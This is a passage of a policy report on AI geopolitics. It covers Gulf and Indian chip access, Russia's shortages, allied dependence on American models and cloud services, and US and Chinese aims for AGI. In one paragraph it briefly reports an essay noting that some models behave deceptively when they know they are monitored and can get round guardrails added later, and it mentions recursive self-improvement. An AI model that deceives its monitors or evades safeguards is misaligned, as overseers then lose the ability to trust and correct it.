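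Delivery was slower. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had brought the equivalent of 21,500 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, into the UAE. That month the Commerce Department licensed G42 to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300s, if it met security and reporting requirements. Builders finished the first two buildings on the campus in December 2026, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. The buildings will provide 200 megawatts of capacity, or 4 per cent of the planned total, once engineers have tested the equipment.

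The UAE no longer needs most of its licences for American chips. On 10 July, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) moved the country from American export-control group D:4 to A:5. Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, can now import AI chips without a licence, as can G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies, among them Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027, and they must reapply if they have not become American companies by then.

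*The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) mainly objects that removing the licences also removed the security conditions, including limits on Chinese companies' remote use of Emirati data centres. The November rule appears to restore part of that limit. Under the July rule, approved buyers must still obey BIS's restrictions on how chips are used, which include the new cap on serving Chinese companies. G42 can therefore rent Chinese companies the equivalent of up to about 760 H100s without a licence.

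BIS justified the upgrade by citing the UAE's help in the American war with Iran, its status as a "Major Defense Partner" since 2024 and its investments in the United States. Leber and colleagues found no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concessions over China or Russia. ServerNews' *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that investors, some of them Emirati, planned to put $500 million into World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company linked to Trump. Trump declared $263 million from selling a stake in it. All this makes the decision weaker evidence of what American strategy required, though it does not prove that the UAE bought the decision.

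### Saudi Arabia's Humain

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, an AI company that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched in May 2025 and chairs. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, has said that the company will not buy equipment from Huawei. That promise does not bind the Saudi state. In early 2025 Aramco, the national oil company, was running DeepSeek's model in a data centre in Dammam.

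Humain's plans are far ahead of its deliveries. In November 2025 it said it would buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, and within hours the Commerce Department licensed up to 35,000, on the same terms as for G42. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Humain and Nvidia agreed in October 2026 to install about 27,000 chips, with up to 84 megawatts of capacity, in phases starting before the end of the year. xAI plans a 500-megawatt data centre with Humain. Humain's full target is more than 6 gigawatts, and it is trying to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors (الاقتصادية, *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب*, 2026).

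Saudi Arabia did not receive the same upgrade as the UAE, so Humain still depends on licences. Both countries are absolute monarchies, so regime type does not explain the difference.

### What the Gulf's rulers want from AI

The Emirati and Saudi governments want an industry that will outlast oil. Their cheap energy, empty land and wealth suit them to running data centres for foreign customers. They also want AI for their own administrations. Abu Dhabi plans to automate its government services by 2027, and researchers in both countries have built models that work well in Arabic, such as the Emirati Jais and the Saudi ALLaM.

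The UAE's domestic programme also includes control, though officials publicise this less. In 2019 American intelligence officials told the *New York Times* that the Emirati government used ToTok, a popular messaging app, to spy on its users. The app's makers denied it. The Associated Press reported that G42 was the app's only registered shareholder. The reported spying took place years before the large chip deals, so it did not depend on 5 gigawatts of computing.

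Gulf rulers hope that AI will help secure American protection. If Google, Microsoft and OpenAI depend on data centres in the Gulf, the American government has more reason to defend the region. Steven Cook of the Council on Foreign Relations told Semafor that AI is "the mother of all insurance policies".

The war with Iran tested the policy, with mixed results. Iranian drones damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, so American computing did not deter an attack and may have attracted one. The UAE had better access to chips after the war, but BIS credited its military help, not its data centres. Emirati and Saudi investors are also spreading their risks. Leber and colleagues note that MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment company, has put more money into a data centre near Paris for the French developer Mistral, and that Aramco has invested in a French quantum computing firm.

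### India's programme between two powers

India has no defence pact with the United States or China, and political scientists disagree about whether it is still a democracy. In March 2024 its government approved the IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion) over five years. The largest share, about 44 per cent, pays for compute.

Private cloud companies own most of these chips and bid to supply them. The mission pays up to 40 per cent of the cost for approved start-ups, universities and public agencies, which brought the price down to about 65 rupees (less than a dollar) per chip-hour. The first target was 10,000 chips. By early 2026 the scheme had more than 38,000, nearly all of American design, and the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced another 20,000. Spending has been slower than this suggests. The mission's budget for 2025–26 was 20 billion rupees,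 but the finance ministry later cut the estimate to 8 billion.

The best-known beneficiary is Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru that received six months' use of 4,096 H100s to build a model for Indian languages. In February 2026 it presented two models trained from scratch, the larger with 105 billion weights. They are much smaller than the leading American and Chinese models, but officials mainly want AI that can answer a farmer's spoken question in Marathi or Odia. American developers have had little reason to support such languages well. Indian police forces also use AI, mostly systems they bought outside the mission.

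The United States once refused to sell India a supercomputer. India is now in Group A:5 and outside the new restrictions of November 2026, so most Indian buyers need no licence for AI chips. In August 2025 Trump raised tariffs on Indian goods to 50 per cent, partly because India was buying Russian oil, but the administration did not cut off chips. The two governments promised to expand trade in AI chips when they settled the tariff dispute in February 2026. Two weeks later India joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on the AI supply chain. American companies are also building in India on a far larger scale than the Indian government's programme. Google alone has promised $15 billion for a data-centre hub in Visakhapatnam.

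India keeps more distance from China but has not ruled out using its technology. After a deadly border clash in 2020, India banned TikTok and many other Chinese apps, and it has kept Huawei out of its 5G networks. But in January 2025 Vaishnaw said that India would host DeepSeek's open-weight model on Indian servers, where the Chinese developer could not see users' data. Hosting an open model lets India use Chinese technology without depending on a Chinese supplier, though it would still need the developer for newer versions.

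This suits a government that has avoided alliances since independence, but India's freedom to choose its models and suppliers depends on the American government continuing to let it buy chips. The Diffusion Rule would have capped those purchases, and a future administration could bring the cap back.

### Russia without a supplier

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies stopped nearly all legal sales of advanced chips to Russia, and TSMC stopped making processors for Russian designers. Russian factories can make only chips decades behind the leading ones, so developers rely on machines they bought before the war and on chips that dealers bring in through other countries. Bloomberg found that an Indian pharmaceutical company had sent Russia 1,111 high-end Dell servers between April and August 2024. The servers were worth about $300 million,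 and each can hold eight AI chips. Smuggling on this scale can supply a bank or a research institute, but it is an expensive and unreliable way to equip a frontier developer.

Official targets reflect the shortage. Russia's national AI strategy, which Vladimir Putin revised in February 2024, aims to raise the country's supercomputing capacity from 0.073 exaflops in 2022 to at least 1 exaflop (a billion billion calculations a second) in 2030. About 1,000 H100s would be enough if the target refers to the low-precision arithmetic common in AI. If it refers to the high-precision arithmetic of scientific computing, Russia would need roughly 15 times as many, still fewer than India had in its subsidised pool in early 2026.

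Two companies lead Russia's civilian AI programme. Sber, a state-controlled bank, makes GigaChat, and the search company Yandex makes YandexGPT. Both models serve ordinary customers, and both now draw heavily on Chinese models. Yandex began training YandexGPT 5 Pro from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen. Sber trained the largest version of GigaChat 3 itself, but followed the design of a DeepSeek model. In an order published on 1 January 2025, Putin told the government and Sber to work more closely with China on AI. Russia depends on China even more for hardware. In 2024 Antony Blinken, then the US secretary of state, said that 90 per cent of Russia's imported microelectronics came from China.

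China needs Russia less than Russia needs China. Chinese developers want the same scarce chips, and Chinese companies that sell to Russia risk American sanctions. Russia therefore gets models that anyone can download and parts that China can spare, which falls short of a joint programme. Russia has also lost people. When Yandex's Dutch parent company sold its Russian business in 2024, the part that stayed abroad became Nebius, which now rents Nvidia chips to Western customers from data centres in Europe and the United States.

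It is hard to tell how the Russian government ranks its aims for AI because much of the military budget is secret. Its published strategy is mostly about growth, skills and public services. The clearest domestic uses are policing and censorship. Moscow police used facial recognition to find Nikolay Glukhin, who had staged a one-man protest on the metro in 2019, and the European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that this violated his rights. The communications regulator uses a system called Oculus to search for banned images online. Since 2022 the war has probably taken priority for scarce engineers and parts. Cameras and drones also need much less computing power than frontier models, so the chip embargo has held back Russia's civilian ambitions more than its policing or its weapons.

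### The four programmes side by side

Governments publish different figures for compute, so the table can't rank the four exactly.

| | UAE | Saudi Arabia | India | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American rules, December 2026 | No licence for approved buyers | Licence needed | No licence for most buyers | Licence needed, almost always refused |
| Compute | 200 MW built on a planned 5 GW campus | Up to 84 MW in phases from late 2026, over 6 GW planned | More than 38,000 subsidised chips, plus private data centres | Target of 1 exaflop by 2030 |
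| Source of chips | American companies | American companies | American companies, through Indian cloud firms | Pre-war stock, smuggling, China |
| Own models | Falcon, Jais, K2 Think | ALLaM | Sarvam, BharatGen | GigaChat, YandexGPT |
| Main uses | Renting out compute, government services, surveillance | Renting out compute, government services, surveillance | Services in Indian languages, research, policing | Banking and search, policing and censorship, war |

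Relations with Washington explain the first three rows of the table well. They explain much less about the models, since all four countries have built some, even the one without legal access to chips. Language is probably one reason they built their own, because American developers at first paid little attention to Arabic or Marathi. The political system matters most in the last row, but policing appears in every column.

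### Do AI blocs divide democracies from autocracies?

American officials have often described AI as a contest between democracies and autocracies. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, urged democracies to form a technology coalition. The Diffusion Rule came closest to this idea, because all 18 places in its top tier were democracies. The present rules do not follow it, since the Emirati defence ministry can import AI chips without a licence while a Brazilian university needs one. Pax Silica includes Japan and Britain, but also the UAE and Qatar.

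Critics think giving Gulf states access to American chips will do lasting harm. *Silicon Sandstorms*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, warns that Gulf monarchies could use the technology for surveillance, repression or war, and that its spread may weaken the alliances the United States wants to protect. The magazine Inkstick calls the UAE one of the world's leading "digital police states".

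Defenders of the deals mainly argue that China would otherwise fill the gap. The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, argues that broad export controls gave China influence over AI in the Middle East, and that Chinese systems in Gulf infrastructure would let it carry out surveillance there. On this view, the United States is better off if autocracies use American chips rather than Huawei's. The Cipher Brief reported that the White House said in 2025 that the UAE had agreed to "stringent measures" to keep chips from being diverted. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, has argued that the July upgrade to the UAE's export status will improve AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

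This argument depends on how much China could have supplied. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei had offered the UAE and Saudi Arabia only a few thousand of its older AI chips, and had not closed a deal. Neither country could have built a gigawatt campus with so few chips, so the American government had more bargaining power than its defenders suggest and could probably have kept the security conditions. The argument is stronger for cameras, cloud services and open-weight models, which Chinese companies can supply in quantity. The defenders also say little about repression. Their best answer is that withholding chips would not have prevented it, since the UAE was already watching its residents.

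The Gulf cases suggest that regime type doesn't decide which bloc a country belongs to, but it may still affect what governments do once they have the chips. The blocs could also change. Members of Congress are trying to attach stricter chip controls to the annual defence bill, and CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* calls for formal oversight of the Gulf agreements. G42's approval expires in April 2027, when BIS will have to decide whether to renew it and what to ask for in return.

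## How American allies respond to depending on American AI

Most countries with an American defence pact can import AI chips without a licence, so their governments worry more about losing access to American AI than about getting it. They can buy the strongest systems and accept the supplier's terms, or spend more on weaker ones they control. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a series of briefs from the International Centre for Defence and Security, a think tank in Tallinn, distinguishes industrial dependency, where a country can't make a product itself, from political dependency, where foreign suppliers might refuse to provide it.

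### What an ally could lose, and how fast

| What the ally buys | What the supplier or its government could do | How soon it would hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Refuse new sales | Months or years, because installed chips keep working |
| Cloud services | Lock users out, even from servers in their own country | Hours or days |
| Models on the developer's servers | Switch off access | Hours |
| Military software | Stop updates, or cut the data it runs on | Months for updates, minutes for live data |

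Allies' dependence is clearest in their access to models. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, because it feared that users could get round the models' safeguards. Anthropic had no practical way to separate users by nationality on a shared service, so it switched both models off for everyone, three days after launching Fable. The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* says the order was, by several accounts, the first export control on specific AI models.

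The order made no exception for allies. The British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies had lost access in the middle of vital research, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and a European Commission spokesperson said that such measures should not discriminate against partners. Politicians in Canada, France and the Netherlands were also alarmed, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. Anthropic restored Fable at the end of the month. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies had got Mythos back the week before, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

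Cloud services are a less visible weakness. Britain hosts about 4 per cent of the world's AI compute but has sovereign control over only about 0.1 per cent, according to Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). Foreign companies run most of the rest through a "control plane", the software that controls who can use which machine. If these companies or their governments restricted access, British customers could be unable to use servers located in Britain.

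In military systems, the data may matter more than the software that uses it. *Europe's Defense Dilemma* (Fix and Fiott 2026) describes how the United States suspended intelligence cooperation with Ukraine in October 2026, including early warnings of ballistic missiles. Ukraine has no defence pact with the United States, but NATO members, which do, rely on American satellites for similar warnings. Without these warnings, air-defence software is much less useful, even to a country that fully owns it.

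### NATO's principles and the change in American policy

NATO adopted an AI strategy in 2021 and revised it in 2024. It sets six principles for military AI:

- Lawfulness: forces use AI in line with national and international law.
- Responsibility and accountability: identifiable people answer for what a system does.
- Explainability and traceability: people can review how a system reached its result.
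- Reliability: each system has defined uses, and its developers test it for them.
- Governability: people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.
- Bias mitigation: developers and users try to reduce unfair bias in the system and its data.

These principles are not legally binding. In a November 2026 brief, the International Centre for Defence and Security argues that the principles depended on American leadership, and that European governments assumed the weapons they bought from the United States would continue to comply with them. It finds that the second Trump administration has since dropped many of the concerns behind the strategy. Its evidence includes Memorandum-11 and the Pentagon's AI strategy, which both put speed first.

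The two documents show a change in priorities, but that doesn't prove that any particular American system breaks NATO's principles. Testing is a more practical problem. If the Pentagon meets its 30-day target for adopting new models, an ally that wants to check each version for reliability may have to either run an older one, which could make joint operations harder, or skip some checks.

NATO itself relies on American software. In 2025 it bought Palantir's Maven Smart System for its main military headquarters. The system combines intelligence from many sources and helps commanders plan operations. The centre's brief concludes that European members need to be able to use AI, including advanced models, in defence without the United States, and calls for an entirely European AI industry. It also finds that some European forces are far behind others in adopting AI.

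### Britain's £1.1 billion plan

Britain published its plan on 8 June 2026, four days before the Anthropic order, so it was not a reaction to losing access. The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) divides the money roughly as follows:

- £750 million for a national AI supercomputer
- up to £150 million for a venture fund that will invest in chip companies
- £120 million for developing and testing new chips
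- £80 million for training engineers
- £18 million for research on hardware security

The supercomputer is due in 2030, according to the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*. About £400 million of its budget is for specialised chips. Of that, £150 million is an advance promise to buy new designs that meet a set standard, which gives start-ups a customer before they have a finished product. British firms can compete for the money but are not guaranteed to win it.

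British ministers don't aim for complete independence. The plan rules out copying every part of the global supply chain, and a Silicon Valley firm, Playground Global, will run the venture fund. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has defined sovereignty as having enough leverage for Britain to make its own choices, according to the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI*. Parliament's science committee doubted that leverage would be enough. In a July report, covered in Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*, it pointed out that the United States had also limited OpenAI's latest models to a small group of approved American organisations. MPs have also warned that the public sector is locked into Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir, and that American law could give the US government access to public-sector data, according to Computer Weekly.

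Andy Burnham's government, which took office that summer, has added money to the Sovereign AI Fund, which buys shares in British companies and began with £500 million. HM Treasury announced another £60 million in October, and a month later the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund* (2026) put the increase at £140 million. The government promised that the October package would reduce dependence on other countries, but the package also included a biosecurity laboratory that will use up to £200 million of model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic.

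The defence investments are smaller and more specific. In November the Sovereign AI Fund and a national security fund joined a $70 million investment round for Agon, a London company building a simulated battlefield where developers can train and test autonomous systems. The Cabinet Office says Arondite's system for switching between AI suppliers builds on software that the Royal Navy and an army brigade already use. If an American company withdrew its model, the armed forces could switch to another without replacing the rest of the system.

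### Battlefield data from Ukraine

On 24 August 2026 Britain and Ukraine signed a declaration that is due to make Britain the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs. Avengers collects footage from thousands of cameras and infrared sensors across the battlefield and uses it to train models that recognise tanks, artillery, infantry and drones. In return, Britain offers Ukraine help from British universities, researchers and technology companies, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*.

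These data could be valuable because hardly anyone else has them, which is also why police video helped Chinese facial-recognition firms. A British company couldn't buy years of footage of real Russian vehicles under camouflage, smoke and jamming the way it could buy more chips. The data also come from a partner other than the United States, and they give Britain something to offer other allies. The Prime Minister's Office's *Joint Declaration of Intent* (2026) allows the two countries to share the results with others if both agree. It also requires safeguards for data and intellectual property, but it is not legally binding.

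One of the first pilot projects uses Ukrainian data and British technology to turn buried fibre-optic cables into sensors. The government plans to try them at a British military site to guard against hostile spies and protesters, a different purpose from the battlefield work in the announcement. Another project will explore low-power chips for drones and robots.

### France, Germany and their joint projects

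France has gone furthest in giving its armed forces a domestic model. Its military budget law for 2024 to 2030 sets aside about €2 billion for AI, and in January 2026 the armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that gives all its services access to models from Mistral, a Paris developer. The models run on infrastructure under French control, so an American order like the one in June would not switch them off. But the ministry's classified supercomputer, Asgard, contains Nvidia chips, and the American company HPE built it with the French firm Orange. France would still need American hardware to expand or replace it, much as the Plan Calcul relied on American designs.

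Germany has mixed American technology with German control. In 2025 the armed forces' IT company ordered a Google cloud that will run in its own data centres, disconnected from the internet. Google could not shut the system down remotely, but Germany would still need Google for updates. Deutsche Telekom has done something similar for industry with a €1 billion computing centre in Munich that contains about 10,000 Nvidia chips.

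The joint European projects are at an earlier stage. On 2 November 2026, the British and German defence ministers agreed in Berlin to cooperate on military AI and on a missile with a range of more than 2,000 kilometres (*Germany and UK expand defence cooperation*, 2026). They will extend Cyber Lighthouse, an existing cybersecurity project, to joint research, testing and use of AI, according to China Military Online's *Germany, UK accelerate defense cooperation in emerging domains* (2026). Officials and companies will meet in spring 2027 to shape the plan, but the ministers have not named any systems or a budget (Euronews, *UK and Germany to jointly develop military AI in 2027*, 2026).

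Later that month Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden said they intended to join the French-led International Center for Artificial Intelligence in Defence. The members plan to share practices and lessons from operations, and to have the centre fully working during 2027. They still have to write its founding documents, according to The Express Tribune's *Germany, Italy, Poland, Sweden join France* (2026). The announcement gave no budget. Neither project can replace an American supplier yet, and the centre may never be able to, because it is meant for sharing lessons.

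### Japan and South Korea

Japan and South Korea have more immediate reasons to stay close to the United States. North Korea has nuclear weapons that can reach both, and China's navy operates near Japan's southern islands. About 55,000 American troops are based in Japan and 28,500 in South Korea, where an American general would command the combined forces in a war. If an ally's interest in having its own AI depended only on how much it needs American military protection, these two governments should be the least interested.

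South Korea has one of the most ambitious national model programmes of any ally. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams to build Korean models, with a target of 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models. The ministry has strict rules on independence, and in January 2026 it dropped the internet company Naver, partly because Naver's model reused a component of Alibaba's Qwen. The government budgeted about 10 trillion won ($7 billion) for AI in 2026.

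South Korea still gets most of its AI chips from Nvidia, which promised in October 2025 to supply more than 260,000 to the government and Korean companies. But Nvidia also needs South Korea, because SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the fast memory in Nvidia's chips. This gives the South Korean government some of the leverage that British ministers want but would need years to build.

Japan has put more of its money into factories. In late 2024 it announced at least 10 trillion yen (about $65 billion) of public support for chips and AI through fiscal 2030. The main beneficiary is Rapidus, a new company that aims to mass-produce advanced chips in 2027 using technology from IBM. The trade ministry also subsidises compute for domestic model developers, but Japanese civil servants can use OpenAI's models through a government system. In defence, Japan works with the United States on AI safety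 for drones, but it is developing its next fighter with Britain and Italy.

The nearer threat seems to have strengthened both countries' military ties to the United States, but both governments still fund domestic AI. Their large electronics industries are probably the main reason they can do both.

### What AUKUS has delivered

AUKUS, a partnership that Australia, Britain and the United States announced in 2021, is best known for its plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. Its second part, Pillar II, covers shared military technology, including AI. In April 2023 the three countries ran drones and ground vehicles as a single swarm in southern England. They retrained the target-recognition models during flight and passed them between the countries' systems. A later trial in Australia tested whether robotic vehicles could keep working under electronic attack. The three governments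 also agreed to use common AI software on their P-8 patrol aircraft, so that each can process data from the others' submarine-detecting buoys.

The sonar software is the most practical of these results, because all three countries already fly the aircraft. The trials showed that the technology could work together, but they did not produce a common weapon in regular use.

American export law was the best-documented obstacle to Pillar II of AUKUS. Even as close allies, Australia and Britain needed licences to exchange much of their defence technology with the United States until an exemption took effect in September 2024, three years after the AUKUS announcement. The exemption still excludes a list of sensitive items. Secrecy rules also limit what American engineers can show foreign colleagues. Pillar II has had no large budget of its own, so its projects compete for money in three defence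 ministries. The Pentagon spent the second half of 2025 reviewing the whole partnership.

### Does dependence give an ally less say?

Morrow's theory that weaker allies trade autonomy for security predicts that the most dependent allies will have the least say over their own aims. Allies' public positions give this prediction little support. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but France, Germany, Japan and South Korea signed it. A year later, South Korea, Britain, France and Germany signed a declaration on military AI that the United States rejected. Signing required little sacrifice from these governments, so it is weak evidence, but the theory gives little reason to expect South Korea to sign both.

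Complying with American restrictions on trade with China costs allies money. In 2023 Japan restricted exports of 23 types of chip-making equipment after American pressure, and the Netherlands introduced similar controls. Samsung and SK Hynix need American permission to send American tools to their own factories in China. These allies lost some control, though more over their companies' sales than over what their governments want from AI. The pressure came partly from American control of the underlying technology, which would give the US government influence over these companies even without a defence pact.

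American officials use technology to bargain with allies. In December 2025, during a trade dispute, they suspended a technology agreement signed with Britain three months earlier. Britain's close military and intelligence ties with the United States didn't protect it in June 2026 either, when British users lost access to Fable along with everyone else. This fits Farrell and Newman's account of choke points better than Morrow's bargain, in which Britain should have gained some security of supply by giving up autonomy.

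An ally may also avoid pursuing aims it expects the United States to oppose, and such decisions rarely leave a public record. Dependence therefore probably matters more than it appears to from visible disagreements alone.

### Is sovereign AI a waste of money?

Critics of sovereign AI can point to the difference in spending. In early 2026 Amazon, Alphabet and Meta forecast about $500 billion of capital spending for the year, much of it on AI data centres. Britain's plan comes to about $1.5 billion over several years. An ally that spends so much less will probably get a weaker model, and will still run it on imported chips. Tristan Shortland of the IT company Infinity Group says in SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan* that "sovereignty doesn't automatically create capability".

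A weaker system is also less useful every day, whereas the June cut-off lasted about 18 days, or 5 per cent of a year. If a domestic model were 10 per cent less useful to a company than the best American one, the company would lose more by using the domestic model all year than by using the American one and having no model for those 18 days. Ding thinks power comes from spreading a technology widely. If that is right, the money might do more good by helping ordinary firms adopt the best models available.

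That calculation works for tasks that can wait. An air-defence crew can't wait 18 days, and a government can't assume the next cut-off will be as short. But an ally can buy the best American system for everyday use and keep an open-weight model ready on machines it controls. Since the best open-weight models are only some months behind, the backup need not be very weak, and the ally doesn't have to pay to train it. Doubleword's contract should give the British government access to such models.

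Alwin Magimay of PA Consulting, also quoted by SC Media UK, says such a reserve would provide operational sovereignty without strategic sovereignty, because the most capable models would remain under foreign control. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, which makes them awkward for a NATO army, and their developers could stop publishing new ones.

Allies therefore have the strongest case for spending on the ability to switch suppliers, on computers under national control, and on military systems that have to work during a dispute with Washington. The case is much weaker for a single ally building its own frontier model. Researchers at the Oxford Martin School similarly recommend national control of the compute behind critical services, but a joint project with other countries for the most advanced models.

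## Whether the United States and China want the same thing from AI

American allies have to choose between building a frontier model and helping ordinary firms use the models that already exist. Many writers think the United States and China have made opposite choices, with Americans racing to AGI while the Chinese put AI into factories, phones and hospitals. These writers are usually describing a handful of American companies and the Chinese government, so part of the contrast may come from comparing firms with a state.

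### The case that they want different things

*China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, a 2025 essay in The Wire China, calls the story of an escalating race "powerful, yet misleading". It argues that American companies are pursuing superintelligence while Chinese strategy puts long-term development first.

Kyle Chan made the argument more fully in March 2026, in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had announced $650 billion of AI spending for the year, and Chan links this spending to the hope of reaching AGI. Chinese developers also build large models, but Chan thinks they compete mainly on efficiency, adoption and physical products such as robots.

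Chinese developers save compute partly through quantisation, which stores each of a model's weights with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the memory a model needs, so the same chips can hold a model twice as large. Alibaba does this with its Qwen models, and Moonshot has trained a model to run on 4-bit numbers. Most leading Chinese developers also give their weights away and charge for support. As examples of AI in physical products, Chan points to robotaxis, humanoid robots and a ByteDance phone whose assistant can operate apps by itself.

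China's main programme for AI adoption is AI Plus, which the State Council, the country's cabinet, set out in August 2025. It covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Its best-known targets are penetration rates of 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030 for "new-generation" smart devices, AI agents and similar applications. These rates do not measure the share of firms or of the economy that uses AI, and the State Council did not say whether they refer to people, households or companies. A phone with a built-in assistant could count as a smart device, so China might get most of the way to 70 per cent as people replace their old phones, even if factories become no more productive.

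The American spending figure is also a poor measure of how much anyone wants AGI. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent much of their computing capacity to other businesses, and a company can use the same data centre to train a frontier model one year and run models for customers the next.

Statements by the heads of the laboratories are more direct evidence. In February 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman called AGI "a near-term thing", and a month earlier Anthropic's Dario Amodei had predicted something equivalent within 12 to 24 months. Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, quotes both in DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of short expert comments. She adds that laboratory leaders can gain both from meeting their timelines and from missing them, so the dates they give are less trustworthy than their stated ambition.

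### AGI in the 15th Five-Year Plan

In March 2026 the Chinese government published its 15th Five-Year Plan, which guides budgets, regulation and officials' incentives until 2030. The plan calls for "exploring pathways towards AGI development", as translated in *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). No earlier five-year plan had mentioned AGI. National policy had hardly mentioned it since a brief reference at a Politburo session in 2023, although the city of Beijing published measures to promote AGI that year.

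Part of the disagreement over this phrase is about translation. The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean artificial general intelligence or simply general-purpose AI. Costigan prefers "general-purpose", which refers to a system's range of uses rather than its resemblance to human intelligence. "Exploring pathways" also sets no date or method. The premier's annual work report, released at the same time, did not mention AGI, and Costigan infers that officials see it as a longer-term matter. Elsewhere in the plan, officials call for general-purpose and industry-specific models to be developed in parallel.

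Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, writing in the same DigiChina forum, puts more weight on the text around the phrase. The planners also want to look into "ultra-large" computing clusters and achieve breakthroughs in chips, and they support multimodal models and agents. Both an attempt to build AGI and AI Plus would need all of these, so the list is weak evidence for either reading.

The translation problem matters less than it did in March. In November the *Guangming Daily*, a party newspaper, published *我们需要什么样的通用人工智能* ("What kind of AGI do we need?"), an essay by Fan (2026), a researcher at an industry ministry centre. Fan writes "AGI" in Latin letters after the Chinese term and discusses rising benchmark scores, calls for a pause, and models that behave deceptively when they have information about being monitored, so this is clearly the same subject that American laboratories argue about.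 Fan argues that China needs generality it can govern, with safety built into the system's structure because a capable model can get round guardrails added afterwards. The essay shows that an author close to the government can discuss AGI in the party press and favour it on conditions, though one researcher's essay isn't policy.

Nine days later, a commentary on the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's leading theoretical journal, argued that AI's economic value will depend less and less on how quickly capabilities improve, and more on how far they raise productivity. It made recommendations on data, small businesses, a unified national market and jobs. The two articles are compatible, since a government can fund adoption now and still want AGI later, but the *Qiushi* commentary is much closer to AI Plus and to what officials are already funding.

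### Chinese laboratories and self-improving AI

Some Chinese executives have been much less cautious than the planners. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said he hopes to create AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's annual cloud conference that AGI was only a beginning and that AI would later improve itself and surpass people. Chow (2026) reported in *China races against US for AI’s holy grail* that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap with Anthropic, which had said its Mythos model was edging closer to "recursive self-improvement".

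Recursive self-improvement means that AI does the research that produces its successor. 爱范儿's *号称人类造的最后一个AI要来了，刷屏全网的RSI是什么* (2026), an explainer from a Chinese technology outlet, describes a preprint, *The Last AI Built by Humans*, which divides the process into five levels of autonomy. Recursive self-improvement begins when a model can improve the methods of research and development and pass the improvement on to the next model. A model that checks its own answers is only correcting itself. Researchers at ByteDance, Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutions wrote the preprint. The universities are public and the laboratory has government backing, so interest in the subject extends beyond private companies.

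At least some Chinese developers therefore want AGI, but their statements don't show how much compute they spend on it. A company can publish a paper on self-improvement and still use nearly all its chips to serve customers. Chan also treats Liang and Wu as exceptions in an industry where people talk about AGI much less than they do in Silicon Valley.

### What the American government is after

The American government's aims also differ from those of OpenAI or Anthropic. In January 2025 Trump issued an order making it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security, according to the text in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. The order gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan.

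The US AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, makes more than 90 recommendations on subjects such as permits for data centres, deregulation and exports to allies. None sets a target for reaching AGI. The plan identifies slow adoption by large, established organisations as a bigger obstacle for the country than any lack of models, a worry that Chinese planners largely share.

Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, finds the two governments' plans strikingly similar. Both governments treat AI as crucial to strategic competition, try to speed up its development and spread, and support open models despite the safety risks. He sees the largest difference in the role of the state. The American plan mostly removes rules, while Chinese officials intend to organise the supply of chips, computing networks and data themselves.

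The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025, is a partial exception. The Energy Department is to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers, government scientific data and AI agents in one research platform. According to TRT World, the order gave the department 90 days to map the government's computing resources and 120 days to choose the first data sets and models. A year earlier, a congressional advisory commission had recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" effort to reach AGI. Trump's order also compared its effort to the Manhattan Project, but the goal was scientific discovery.

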